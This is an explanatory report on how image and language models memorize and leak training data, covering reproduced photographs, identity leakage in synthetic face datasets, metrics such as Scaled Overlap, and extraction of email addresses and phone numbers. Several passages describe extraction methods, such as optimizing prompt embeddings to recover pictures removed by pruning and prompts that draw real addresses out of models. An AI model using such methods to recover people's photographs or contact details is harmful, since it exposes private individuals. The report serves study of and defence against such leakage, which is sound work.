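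Yarkoni and colleagues also looked at prompts that real people had typed into Stable Diffusion. One user asked for a wall mural of a television character, and the model reproduced a shop's picture of a mural with oranges on it. This confirms that unintentional copying can happen in normal use, but a single example doesn't show how likely an ordinary user is to come across it, and the copied picture was an advertisement for a mural rather than a photograph of a person.

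To test their explanation, Yarkoni and Livni recreated the situation on a small scale. They photographed a coffee mug in three places in their laboratory, pasted 18 patterns onto it, and trained Stable Diffusion further on the 54 resulting pictures, with captions that all ended in the same words. The model then reproduced the laboratory backgrounds, and it produced similar backgrounds even for tea cups, which were not in the new pictures. But when they repeated the experiment with realistic shop images, the model mixed and altered the templates instead of copying them whole. They describe no control in which the captions shared no words. Further training on 54 pictures might produce copies whatever the captions were, so the experiment fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

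### Models that take no prompt

Some image models, including many built to generate faces for research, take no text. Researchers often regarded these as safe because users can't point them to a particular photograph with a caption. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *SIDE* that the model's own output can be used in place of a caption. They had a model generate many pictures, grouped similar ones, and used the groups as labels to steer further generation. Their main experiments required full access to the model.

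The substitute labels work for the same reason captions do. Any label that divides the training pictures into groups leaves the model fewer pictures to average over, and Chen and colleagues say that even random labels increase memorization. Their labels work better than random ones because each corresponds to a dense cluster of similar pictures, where copies are likely.

The test used three collections of celebrity faces and software that scores how likely one picture is to be a copy of another. Scores above 0.6 counted as high similarity, and scores below 0.5 counted as low.

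| Face collection | Images generated | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ-FI | 51,200 | 0.141% | 23.3% |
| CelebA-25000 | 50,000 | 0.030% | 20.5% |
| CelebA | 5,120 | 0.023% | 7.2% |

Without steering, the high-similarity share was 0.044% for the first collection and zero for the other two. The low-similarity shares are much bigger, but they are weak evidence of copying because two portraits with similar hair and lighting might also reach that level. In the smallest test, 0.023% is about one picture.

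The training also made memorization unusually likely. The models went through the face collections between 1,000 and 3,000 times, which is roughly equivalent to training once on a dataset with that many copies of each photograph. Repeating all the data this often would be infeasible for a web-scale model, but easy for a small company with a few thousand portraits.

Chen and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards photographs it was known to have memorized. About 670 of 512,000 outputs were close copies, but they repeated only about 30 different pictures.

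### Does removing part of the model remove the picture?

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to delete a memorized picture from a model that has already been trained. In one approach, called pruning, they find the parts of the network that seem responsible for the copy and set their weights to zero. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

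A picture counted as memorized if at least one of ten outputs scored above 0.7 for similarity to the original. This was true of 98% of the pictures before pruning, 20% after pruning with NeMo, and none after pruning with Wanda, so both methods seemed largely successful.

The software converts every prompt into a list of numbers before it reaches the image network. Kowalczuk and colleagues next adjusted those numbers directly to try to bring the pictures back. With the adjusted numbers, models pruned with NeMo reproduced 99% of the pictures, and those pruned with Wanda reproduced 72%.

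A search like this could in principle make a model draw a picture it had never stored. To test for this, the researchers ran the same search on pictures the model had not memorized, and it recovered almost none of them. Reliably producing one took more than ten times as many search steps. The pruned models must therefore have kept something specific to the memorized pictures.

The pictures also don't seem to be stored in any one place. Starting from 100 random inputs, the search found 100 different inputs that reproduced the same photograph, and these activated the network in very different patterns. Pruning stops the original caption from producing the photograph, but other inputs still can. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda removed the pictures but badly damaged the model's other output.

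Adjusting the whole network worked better. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for inputs that made the model reproduce a memorized picture, and trained it to respond to them with similar but different pictures. Afterwards the search recovered only 2%, all from one heavily duplicated picture, and overall image quality did not suffer. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search recovered 6%. But the method can help the people in the photographs only if the developer already knows which pictures the model has memorized.

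It is unclear how much the failure of pruning matters in everyday use. People don't type lists of numbers into an image generator, so a pruned model that runs on a company's servers may protect people quite well from accidental copies. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill can recover the photograph from them.

### Newer models and medical images

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Researchers keep using it because, according to Kowalczuk and colleagues, it is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that return memorized pictures.

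Yarkoni and Livni tried their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, all from 2024. All three still reproduced some templates, though less than older models did. Midjourney's versions were mostly altered but still closely resembled the source. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer returned one shop picture in response to a short phrase, but it produced distorted versions when given the full product description. Yarkoni and Livni gave examples but no rates. They also used phrases that had worked on the 2022 model, which would miss anything that only the newer models had memorized.

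There is even less evidence about medical images. Nasr and colleagues did not measure copying of medical images, but they warn that a model trained on sensitive images would probably leak them. They raised this partly because other researchers had proposed using diffusion models to protect patients, by publishing generated scans in place of real ones. Kowalczuk and colleagues list a 2023 study of three-dimensional medical scans, by Dar and colleagues, among the work showing that diffusion models memorize training data. Hospital collections are likely to be small, so a model would train on each scan many times, and detailed clinical labels could act like rare names. Both would make copying more likely than in a model trained on the whole web.

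### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

The 0.03% for Stable Diffusion is a share of captions, not the chance that a user gets somebody's photograph. Nasr and colleagues chose those captions because the pictures they described had so many duplicates, and they tried each caption 500 times. An ordinary user who types something else once has a much lower chance of getting one of those 109 pictures.

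On the other hand, their standard for a copy was strict. They did not count identity leakage, such as a new and perfectly recognizable picture of Barack Obama. They also left more than 99% of the training pictures untested. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used a looser standard that includes copied objects that are not pixel-identical. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, this study found that 0.5–2% of generated images duplicated training material. But its prompts also came from captions in LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, so this is not a rate for ordinary use either.

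The rate for ordinary use would be

*R* = Σ *q*(*p*) × *c*(*p*),

where *q*(*p*) is the share of all requests that use prompt *p*, and *c*(*p*) is the chance that this prompt returns a real person's photograph. The experiments measure *c* for prompts that researchers picked. To estimate *R*, somebody would have to run a random sample of real requests and check the results against the training data. Companies that run image generators have both, but none seems to have published such a test.

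Even a very low rate of reproduction could matter to the people in the photographs. If one output in a million reproduces a certain portrait, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* outputs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*. The chance is 63% after a million outputs and nearly 100% after ten million, which a popular service could produce quickly. The portrait would probably appear on somebody's screen every few days, even though any one user would almost never see it. The risk also varies greatly from person to person. Most people whose pictures are in the training data may never appear in an output, while someone who once modelled a blank T-shirt could appear whenever a user asks for a picture of a blank T-shirt.

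## How can a leaked identity be told apart from a coincidence?

A generated face can resemble someone whose photographs were in the training data purely by coincidence. The resemblance is a leak only if the model would not have produced it without training on those photographs.

### Training with and without the data

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement for text. For a training document *x*, counterfactual memorization is

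mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*f*, *x*) | *f* trained with *x*] − E[*M*(*f*, *x*) | *f* trained without *x*].

Here *f* is a trained model and *M* is its performance on the document *x*, measured here as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. E is an average over many models, each trained on a different random selection of documents. A score near zero means that models predict *x* about as well when they weren't trained on it.

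Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections. Each model got a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. Models trained on one text in capital letters predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that had not seen it. For two nearly identical reports on stock options, the difference was only 4 percentage points, because models could learn the wording from other reports of the same kind.

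Photographs of faces could score low for the same reason repeated text does. CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 photographs scraped from the web, has about 47 pictures of each person. Leaving out one of them would change little, so any single photograph could score close to zero even if the model had learned the person's face thoroughly. A test for identity leakage therefore has to remove every photograph of the person, and *M* has to be something like the chance that a generated face matches theirs.

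*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that researchers can observe how a model performs after training on *x*, but have to estimate how it would have performed without it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without *x*. To test a picture this way, *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes retraining the model without the data in question, generating the picture again from the same random noise, and comparing the new picture with the old one.

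*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports such a test on 60 generated images, using a small set of simple pictures and a set of celebrity faces. For each image, the researchers removed the 1,000 training pictures that seemed most influential and trained a new model from scratch. That is feasible for a small research model, but Webster and Furon, in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, consider it not worthwhile to retrain the very large models behind many products.

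Retraining once might not show whether a resemblance is a leak or a coincidence. According to *TRAP* (2026), a study of language models, comparing a model trained with an example to one trained without it gives the right answer on average. But a single comparison is noisy, because two training runs also differ by chance.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) describes a test that avoids retraining by accounting for how common the output is. "John Doe" is a likely ending for "The murder was committed by" even if the model never saw that sentence. The test divides a phrase's probability after its own training context by its average probability after unrelated contexts, and counts the phrase as memorized only if the ratio is high. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier tests had labelled as memorized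 did not count as memorized under this one. In a check on 50 examples, the ratio correlated fairly well (0.71) with scores from retraining. A similar test might work for images by checking whether a face that appears for one prompt also appears for unrelated ones. However, a face that kept appearing could be either a common type or a real person the model had heavily memorized.

### When two models draw the same face

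Researchers can also replace the whole training set. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then had both models generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the models returned near-copies of their own training pictures. With 100,000 each, they produced almost the same face, and it no longer resembled any picture in either set. No single photograph can have caused such a face, because a model that never saw that photograph produces almost the same one.

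This is weaker evidence about people than about photographs. The collection, CelebA, has about 20 pictures of each of some 10,000 celebrities, so unless the researchers divided it by person, most of the celebrities were in both halves. The length of training also matters. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), two models, each trained on only 2,048 photographs, generated images nearly identical to each other's until they began to memorize their training data, so even a model trained on a small dataset need not leak if the developer stops training early enough.

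A developer can also build a model so that data can be removed later. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) train a separate add-on for each source of data, such as one artist's portfolio, on top of a fixed base model. A rule set in advance combines the add-ons for each prompt. No source affects another's add-on or the rule, so removing an add-on gives exactly the images that the model would have produced without that source. If a person's photographs were one of the sources, removing their add-on would show directly whether the photographs caused the resemblance. But the method doesn't work on existing models, and it can't remove anyone whose pictures were used to train the base model.

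*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) describes a related design, a group of diffusion models trained on different parts of the data. As the training set grew, images became harder to attribute to particular sources, and some had no single source. The researchers removed only one source at a time, so several sources together might still have influenced those images. Even so, some generated faces may not be traceable to any one person, although the models learned from real faces.

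### Counting matches above a threshold

Most studies of identity leakage skip the causal test. They take each synthetic image, use a face recognizer to find the most similar photograph in a real dataset, and count the image as leaked if the similarity is above a threshold, often one with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. That threshold may be reasonable at a border gate, which compares one traveller with one passport, but a leakage study compares each face with an entire dataset.

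If the false match rate is *f*, a search through *N* photographs gives *N* × *f* false matches on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from the US standards agency, sets out.

| Real dataset | Photographs | Expected false matches per face at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 70,000 | 70 | 7 |
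| CelebA | 200,000 | 200 | 20 |
| CASIA-WebFace | 494,000 | 494 | 49 |
| WebFace4M | 4.2 million | 4,200 | 420 |

Even in the most favourable case, FFHQ with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match is 99.9%. To keep that chance to 1% for CASIA-WebFace, the recognizer could make only one false match in about 49 million comparisons. The formula treats comparisons as independent, but pictures of the same person tend to match or fail together. This makes little difference here. Even if each of the 10,572 people in CASIA-WebFace counted only once, a new face would match about 11 of them by chance at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

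A threshold chosen on one set of photographs often gives a different false match rate on another, which the table also doesn't account for. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) found that a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for men had a rate of about 1 in 10,000 for women. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four recognizers at fixed thresholds, and all four had a higher false match rate for African-American faces than for Caucasian ones. A generator that produces mostly women could therefore appear to leak more than one that produces mostly men, even if neither leaks anything. Generated images also differ from photographs in ways that may shift the scores.

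### Early studies of leaked identities

Identity leakage happens. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (2021) shows faces from a GAN next to training photographs, and many of the pairs plainly show the same person in different poses. Researchers disagree about how common this is, and the early attempts to measure it lacked a good comparison group.

Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, generated 70,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ. They used five face recognizers to test whether real faces were closer to generated faces than to each other. This was true with only two of the recognizers, which ranked second and fourth for accuracy, and the opposite was true with two others. One recognizer, set to a threshold that wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of real people, matched real faces with generated ones 6.6 times as often. Tinsley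 and colleagues concluded that being in the training data makes a person 6.6 times more likely to be falsely matched.

But their baseline compared training members with each other, when it should have compared people outside the training set with generated faces. They had 12,004 photographs of 333 people who were not in FFHQ, but used them only to rank the recognizers. They had also set the generator to pull each face halfway towards the average face. If that halved the spread of the faces in every direction, the variance would fall to a quarter. In ten dimensions, the formula given earlier for averaged faces would then predict about ten times as many close matches, even without any leakage.

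Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared six synthetic datasets with the photographs used to train their generators. Nearly every synthetic image had a match at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly what the table predicts from chance. Because such scores could not prove leakage, they inspected the most similar pairs by eye. They discarded images without a face, pairs of children (who are hard for both software and people to tell apart), and pairs that did not convince the observers. They published only examples on which several observers agreed unanimously.

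All six datasets still had convincing matches, including DCFace, whose makers had already removed the faces most similar to training photographs. This is better evidence than a count of scores, but it also lacks a control. Observers might have found convincing doubles in an unrelated dataset of the same size too.

The choice of threshold can decide the result. *Vec2Face* (2024), which introduces a face generator of the same name, required a similarity of 0.7 for a match and found no leakage in DCFace or in 5 million faces from its own generator. But using a different test, Ji and colleagues matched 46% of Vec2Face identities to real people.

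### Phantom leakage

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, added the missing control by running the usual test on data the generators had never used. It compared nine synthetic datasets with four real ones, using five recognizers and a threshold of 1 in 1,000. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, used one recognizer and looked for matches only in CASIA-WebFace.

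All or nearly all the images in each of the nine datasets counted as leaks from CASIA-WebFace, although five of the datasets had been made without it. In the clearest case, SynFace, the generator learned only from FFHQ, yet 100% of the images appeared to leak from both CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this phantom leakage. Datasets scraped from the web often include the same celebrities, so a few of these matches may be real leaks of people in both collections, but that can hardly account for every image.

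The closest pairs of *different* real people within CASIA-WebFace were also above the threshold, and they were even more alike than the synthetic faces and their closest matches. The usual test would therefore count the people in these pairs as leaks of each other.

The measured leakage rate also varied with the recognizer. For HyperFace, another synthetic dataset, the rate against CelebA was 0.3% with one recognizer, 57.4% with a second and 97.4% with a third. HyperFace's generator was trained on CelebA, so some of these matches could be real leaks, but these rates aren't enough to determine how many.

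They do show that a threshold set on one collection can give a very different false match rate on another. Both the 0.3% and the 97.4% came from thresholds set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 on another collection. At that rate, each image should have had about 200 false matches. If the comparisons were independent and every match was false, the actual rates were about 1 in 67 million and 1 in 55,000.

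### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues replace the threshold with a comparison to real people. They measure how similar each synthetic face is to the nearest real face. They then do the same for each real face, ignoring other pictures of the same person, and average the similarities over the five recognizers. Their score, Scaled Overlap, is

SO = 100 × ∫ *f*_S(*x*) *F*_R(*x*) d*x*,

where *f*_S is the distribution of similarities for synthetic faces and *F*_R(*x*) is the share of real faces whose nearest match has a similarity below *x*.

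SO is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic face is closer to its nearest real person than a randomly chosen real face is to its own. For example, if four real faces have nearest-match similarities of 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and three synthetic faces have 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, the synthetic similarities are higher than one, three and four of the real ones. That is 25%, 75% and 100%, which average to an SO of 67.

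An SO of 50 is the baseline for no leakage, because if synthetic faces were simply new people from the same population, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way. Above 50, synthetic faces tend to be closer to real people than real people are to each other. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also compute SO for whole identities, by averaging the embeddings of all the pictures of each real or synthetic person before comparing.

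| Synthetic dataset | Compared with | Did it use that data? | SO, single images | SO, whole identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| SynFace | CASIA-WebFace | No | 13.0 | 20.8 |

SynFace's apparent leakage from CASIA-WebFace falls from 100% to a score well below 50. Of the 36 pairs of synthetic and real datasets, 20 had no known link, and none of these scored above 50 for whole identities. Three of the 16 linked pairs scored above 50. These results are a large improvement on those of the threshold test. Still, the evidence against IDNet is much weaker than the evidence against CemiFace, because IDNet's score of 57.1 is less than ten points above IDiff-Face's score for data it never used.

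CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the faces it leaked came from WebFace4M, the dataset that supplied the identities for it to generate. Someone in WebFace4M could therefore be told truthfully that the generator was not trained on their photographs, even though it had reproduced their face.

CemiFace also included five copies of a real photograph among its 55 images of each synthetic person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues removed the copies and reported new scores of 0.89 for identities and 0.49 for single images. These must be fractions of 1, equivalent to 89 and 49 on the scale used above. If 9% of the images are copies that score 100 and the rest score 49, the average is 53.6, which is close to the original 53.7 and supports this reading.

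So without the copies, a single CemiFace image was about as close to a real photograph as expected by chance, but the identity the images shared was far closer to a real person than chance would explain. Averaging many pictures cancels out pose and lighting and leaves the face they share. Viewers may do something similar when they see an AI character in many scenes, so a likeness that nobody would notice in one picture could become obvious over a series.

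An SO score below 50 does not show that a dataset is free of leaks. When the researchers mixed real photographs into HyperFace, SO rose in proportion to the share they added. Suppose a dataset would score 20 without leaks, but a tenth of its faces are leaks that score 100. Its overall score is 28, which looks safe. DCFace scored 43.4 against CASIA-WebFace, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's observers found convincing matches in it.

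### One person's complaint

None of this would tell the nurse whether the face on the dental clinic's poster came from her photographs. Scaled Overlap describes a dataset as a whole, and computing it requires the real data behind the generator, which many developers keep secret. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to infer which real dataset was behind a generator from a face recognizer trained on its synthetic images. They picked the right one of seven datasets in 54.5% of cases, which is much better than guessing, but the method identifies a dataset and not a person. Webster and Furon note that when the training set is unknown, nobody can guarantee that an accusation based on such tests is true.

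A strong resemblance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the people likely to complain are those who resemble the face. By one estimate given earlier, an invented face has about 370 living doubles, as judged by face recognition software. An advertisement that reached 20 million people would reach about one of them on average, and that person could sincerely complain and provide photographs that the software would match to the face.

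Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend examining individual outliers by hand, with several recognizers. For most synthetic images, the ten closest real photographs showed six to eight different people, which suggests a blend or a chance match. If all ten show the complainant, a leak is more plausible. If the output repeats the background and shirt folds from one of her photographs, that is enough to show the photograph was copied, without any statistics.

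Otherwise, the developer's records matter most. If they show that the nurse was in neither the training data nor any other input, nothing leaked, and the match is a coincidence unless somebody deliberately imitated her. If they show that she was in the training data, the match could still be a coincidence, because people in the data have chance doubles too. The developer could then retrain the model without her several times and count how often it still produces her likeness from the same prompt and noise. Few developers would do that for one complaint, although courts have begun to ask producers to reproduce the steps that created a disputed face.

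## What personal details can language models repeat from their training data?

A generated phone number is easier to check against real people than a generated face, because it either matches someone's number or doesn't, while faces can be more or less alike. The hard part with text is finding out whether a detail came from the training data or matched a real person's by chance.

### How a model comes to recite a phone number

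Suppose the nurse's number appears on a web page after the words "To swap shifts, ring". A language model has no directory to look it up in. It calculates a probability for each next token, so the probability of the whole number is a product:

P(number) = P(*t*₁ | context) × P(*t*₂ | context, *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | context, *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

If a model generates a phone number one digit at a time and has learned only the format of phone numbers, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting each digit right. Its chance of producing a particular person's ten-digit number is then about one in ten billion. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 95%, the chance of producing the whole number is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

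Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in the training text more probable. With ordinary prose, the model can improve by learning grammar and facts that also help with other text. Hardly any general pattern predicts the last digits of a phone number, so the model can improve on them only by storing them. A single web page changes the weights very little, but a number in an email signature appears again every time somebody quotes the message in a reply, so training can reinforce it many times.

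Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured the effect of repetition using the Enron emails, about half a million messages from a US energy company that regulators made public. They collected 315,000 outputs from seven older models whose training data included these emails, then searched the outputs for the addresses and phone numbers in that data.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
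|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14 to about 50 | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| About 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

These totals combine all seven models, so any single model would output fewer. Larger models output far more than small ones. In one family of models that differed only in size, increasing the number of weights ninefold raised the count of real addresses from 6 to 263 per 5,000 prompts.

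Context from the training data also helps a model repeat personal details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested a model with 6.9 billion weights on 483 personal details from its training data, all checked by hand. They gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each detail, and it completed 13.6% of the details exactly. Their percentages work out to 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and 6 of 142 phone numbers.

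A model can repeat real email addresses even when the prompt doesn't come from a real email. Makhlouf and colleagues gave their largest model, GPT-J, an email header with the "From", "To" and "Subject" lines left empty. It wrote 374 real addresses per 5,000 prompts, nearly as many as the 413 it wrote when given the opening words of real emails. Sentences that led up to an address, such as "please send an email to", produced only 114. So someone who pastes in a blank email template could get a stranger's address without looking for one, at least from a model without chat training, like GPT-J.

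### The first studies

The first study to show that a large language model could output its training data tested GPT-2, a small predecessor of ChatGPT. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the study, recalls in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) that the team checked 1,800 candidate outputs by hand, searching for each one online, and found that about 600 were memorized.

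*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a 2026 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, divides the 604 confirmed copies by the more than 600,000 generated texts to get a rate of about 0.1%. But the team that generated the texts never checked most of them. A third of the texts it did check were copies, but it had picked those because they looked suspicious. Neither figure is the rate for GPT-2's output as a whole.

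A later study found a prompt that made ChatGPT output memorized text with very high probability, even though OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. According to Carlini, ChatGPT did this much more often than earlier models, and the researchers could not explain why. Most of the text was boilerplate that appears on many websites. Carlini stresses that these studies look for the worst case and report a minimum, so they don't show what an ordinary user would see.

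### Recall or a good guess?

Most personal details that a model writes are invented. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, it wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per 5,000 prompts, of which 27 were in the Enron part of its training data. Of the 939 phone numbers it wrote, 15 were in that part. The true number of repeated details may be somewhat higher, because the study did not count real addresses and phone numbers from elsewhere in the training data.

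Even a match with the training data can be luck, because models learn which digits tend to go together. If the model had picked ten digits at random each time, 939 attempts would have produced about 0.003 matches with the 27,262 known numbers. The model produced 15, but that gap doesn't by itself show that it recalled whole numbers. Subramani and colleagues found that area codes were five times as likely to be right as full numbers. If all of a company's numbers share their first six digits, and 2,000 of the 10,000 possible endings appear in the data, a model that has learned only those six digits and guesses the rest at random will produce a match one time in five.

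Names are even easier to match by chance. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on private German hospital records and tested whether they then produced patients' and doctors' names. In the loosest test, the model received a name's first letter and the text before it, and any name from the records counted as a match. One small Llama model scored 11,754 matches, but it had scored 9,638 before training on the records, presumably because many Germans have the same names.

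Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks are guesses of this kind. They measure how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

*c* = (length of the longest string that the prompt and the detail share) / (length of the detail).

One study tested three models in 32 languages and measured how much of each email address already appeared in the prompt. If the prompt contains nine of an address's twelve characters in a row, the overlap is 0.75. Given the 100 tokens before each address, the largest model completed about 1% of the addresses. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it didn't, and it completed almost none with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers it got right differed by only a digit or two from a fax number or extension in the prompt. The models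 could also complete addresses that were not in their training data if the overlap was high.

This is a strong objection to counting every match as a leak. It doesn't rule out memorization, because a model can also memorize an address that contains its owner's name. When the researchers simply asked for lists of phone numbers, the largest model wrote 2,074 real ones. Luo and colleagues consider that negligible because it was under 0.3% of the numbers generated, but it may matter to the people whose numbers appeared.

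The same objection applies to one of the newest studies. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, two families of models with published weights, would complete a personal detail from the web when given the 200 tokens before it. The Llama model with 3 billion weights completed 7% of email addresses and 13% of phone numbers. The Qwen model with 7 billion completed 7% and 9.5%. The paper ranks Twitter handles as the most exposed and phone numbers as the least, but it tested three times as many handles as phone numbers. Both models completed a larger share of the phone numbers than of any other type of detail tested.

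Nazare and colleagues also translated the prompts into four languages. For these two models, the translated prompts produced 55–69% as many correct email addresses as the English originals, while reworded English prompts produced only a quarter to a third as many. The researchers infer that the models store a memorized fact in a form that several languages share. But a faithful translation also keeps names and web addresses, so the models may instead be guessing email addresses from those. Translation reduced the number of correct phone numbers, which can't be guessed from a name, much more than it reduced correct email addresses. The study did not control for guessing, and the makers of Llama and Qwen have not confirmed that they trained on these web pages.

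### What further training does

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, offer better evidence of recall. They used 200 Enron email addresses, excluding any that followed a standard pattern such as first name, dot, surname. They also made up 100 employees as decoys, with addresses that appear nowhere in the Enron emails, so a model could produce one only by guessing.

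The researchers first tested three models that their makers had already trained to follow instructions and decline some requests. They then trained each model further on 1,052 trivia questions, rewarding correct answers. None of the questions contained an email address or other private detail.

| Model | Real addresses recovered before (of 200) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
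| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 |

None of the models produced a decoy address. The trivia contained nothing about Enron, so the models must have had the addresses, or most of what they needed to work them out, before this training. Practice at recalling obscure facts seems to have made the addresses easier to retrieve.

The increase may be somewhat overstated, because the "after" figures come from the point in training at which each model recovered the most. The decoys are also harder to guess than some of the real addresses, because they end in arbitrary digits, while a real address might use a guessable nickname. And the Enron emails are unusually exposed, since researchers have copied and studied them for two decades.

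The results still give reason for caution about safety training. Qwen3-8B refused 86% of requests for an address before the trivia and 81% afterwards, while DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change. A developer who looked only at refusals would see little change, although Qwen3-8B now recovered ten times as many addresses.

Further training on personal data can make a language model reveal details about people who are not in the new data but share a name with someone who is. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained models on text with email addresses inserted, each exactly once. Some addresses could not be extracted right after the model was trained on them, but could be after it was trained on other people's similar addresses. To test the cause, the researchers took 177 such addresses, removed later text containing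 the same names, and repeated the training. All but 10 of the addresses could then no longer be extracted.

They also found that adding some people's details could raise the leakage of other people's as much as 7.5 times, and that removing one person's details could expose somebody else's. A right to withdraw from training may therefore protect the person who uses it but put someone else's details at greater risk.

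The hospital study had more mixed results. Further training on the records raised the number of correct names from 25 to 91 in the smallest Llama model but lowered it from 83 to 48 in the largest, under the strictest matching and with the first letter of each name supplied. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it, unlike in the Enron study. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the task matter more. A hospital therefore probably can't tell which patients are at risk just from how often their names appear.

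### Recall, search and inference

A chatbot can also give out a correct personal detail without having memorized it. ICLE points out that the detail may come from the user's own prompt, an uploaded document or a live web search. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risks of AI agents piecing together a person's public traces.

How the nurse can stop a chatbot from giving out her number depends on where the chatbot got it. If it found the number through a search, she can ask the website to take it down, and later searches should stop finding it. If the model memorized the number, it can still repeat it after the page is deleted, until somebody retrains or edits the model. The simplest way to check is to turn off search, start a new conversation and ask again several times. If the number keeps coming back, it probably comes from the model, though a user can't always tell whether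 a commercial chatbot is searching in the background.

It is hard to tell whether a model has recalled a personal detail or inferred it. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, ran studies in which 303 EU residents looked at what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated about them. For ordinary people, the model was right at least 60% of the time on each of 11 attributes out of 50, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. Many of these are easy to guess. A first name usually indicates gender, and a surname often suggests a language. The model was also often right about sexual orientation, but always answering "heterosexual" would often be right too. Staufer and Morehouse note that the model correctly predicted blue eyes even though brown is the most common colour worldwide. Europe would be a fairer comparison, because the participants lived in the EU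 and blue eyes are much more common in Europe.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) proposes a way to separate what a model has learned about a person from what it guesses from their name. To test whether a model links a woman named Jane to the job of biologist, the method measures how much more probable "biologist" becomes when a sentence names Jane instead of "this person", then subtracts part of the average increase for people with similar names. If much of the increase remains, the model has probably learned something about this particular Jane. Across 15 models and 200 people, the links were stronger for larger models and for people with a bigger presence on the web.

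Inferring a personal detail can intrude on someone's privacy as much as repeating a memorized one, particularly if it concerns health or sexuality. But an inferred detail has no stored record to delete, and the model could make the same guess about someone who isn't in its training data. The guess could also be wrong, which raises the separate problem of false statements about real people.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

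The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets people see, correct and in some cases erase the personal data an organization holds about them. These rights may apply to a trained model if it contains personal data. Otherwise, they may apply only to the training data and perhaps the outputs.

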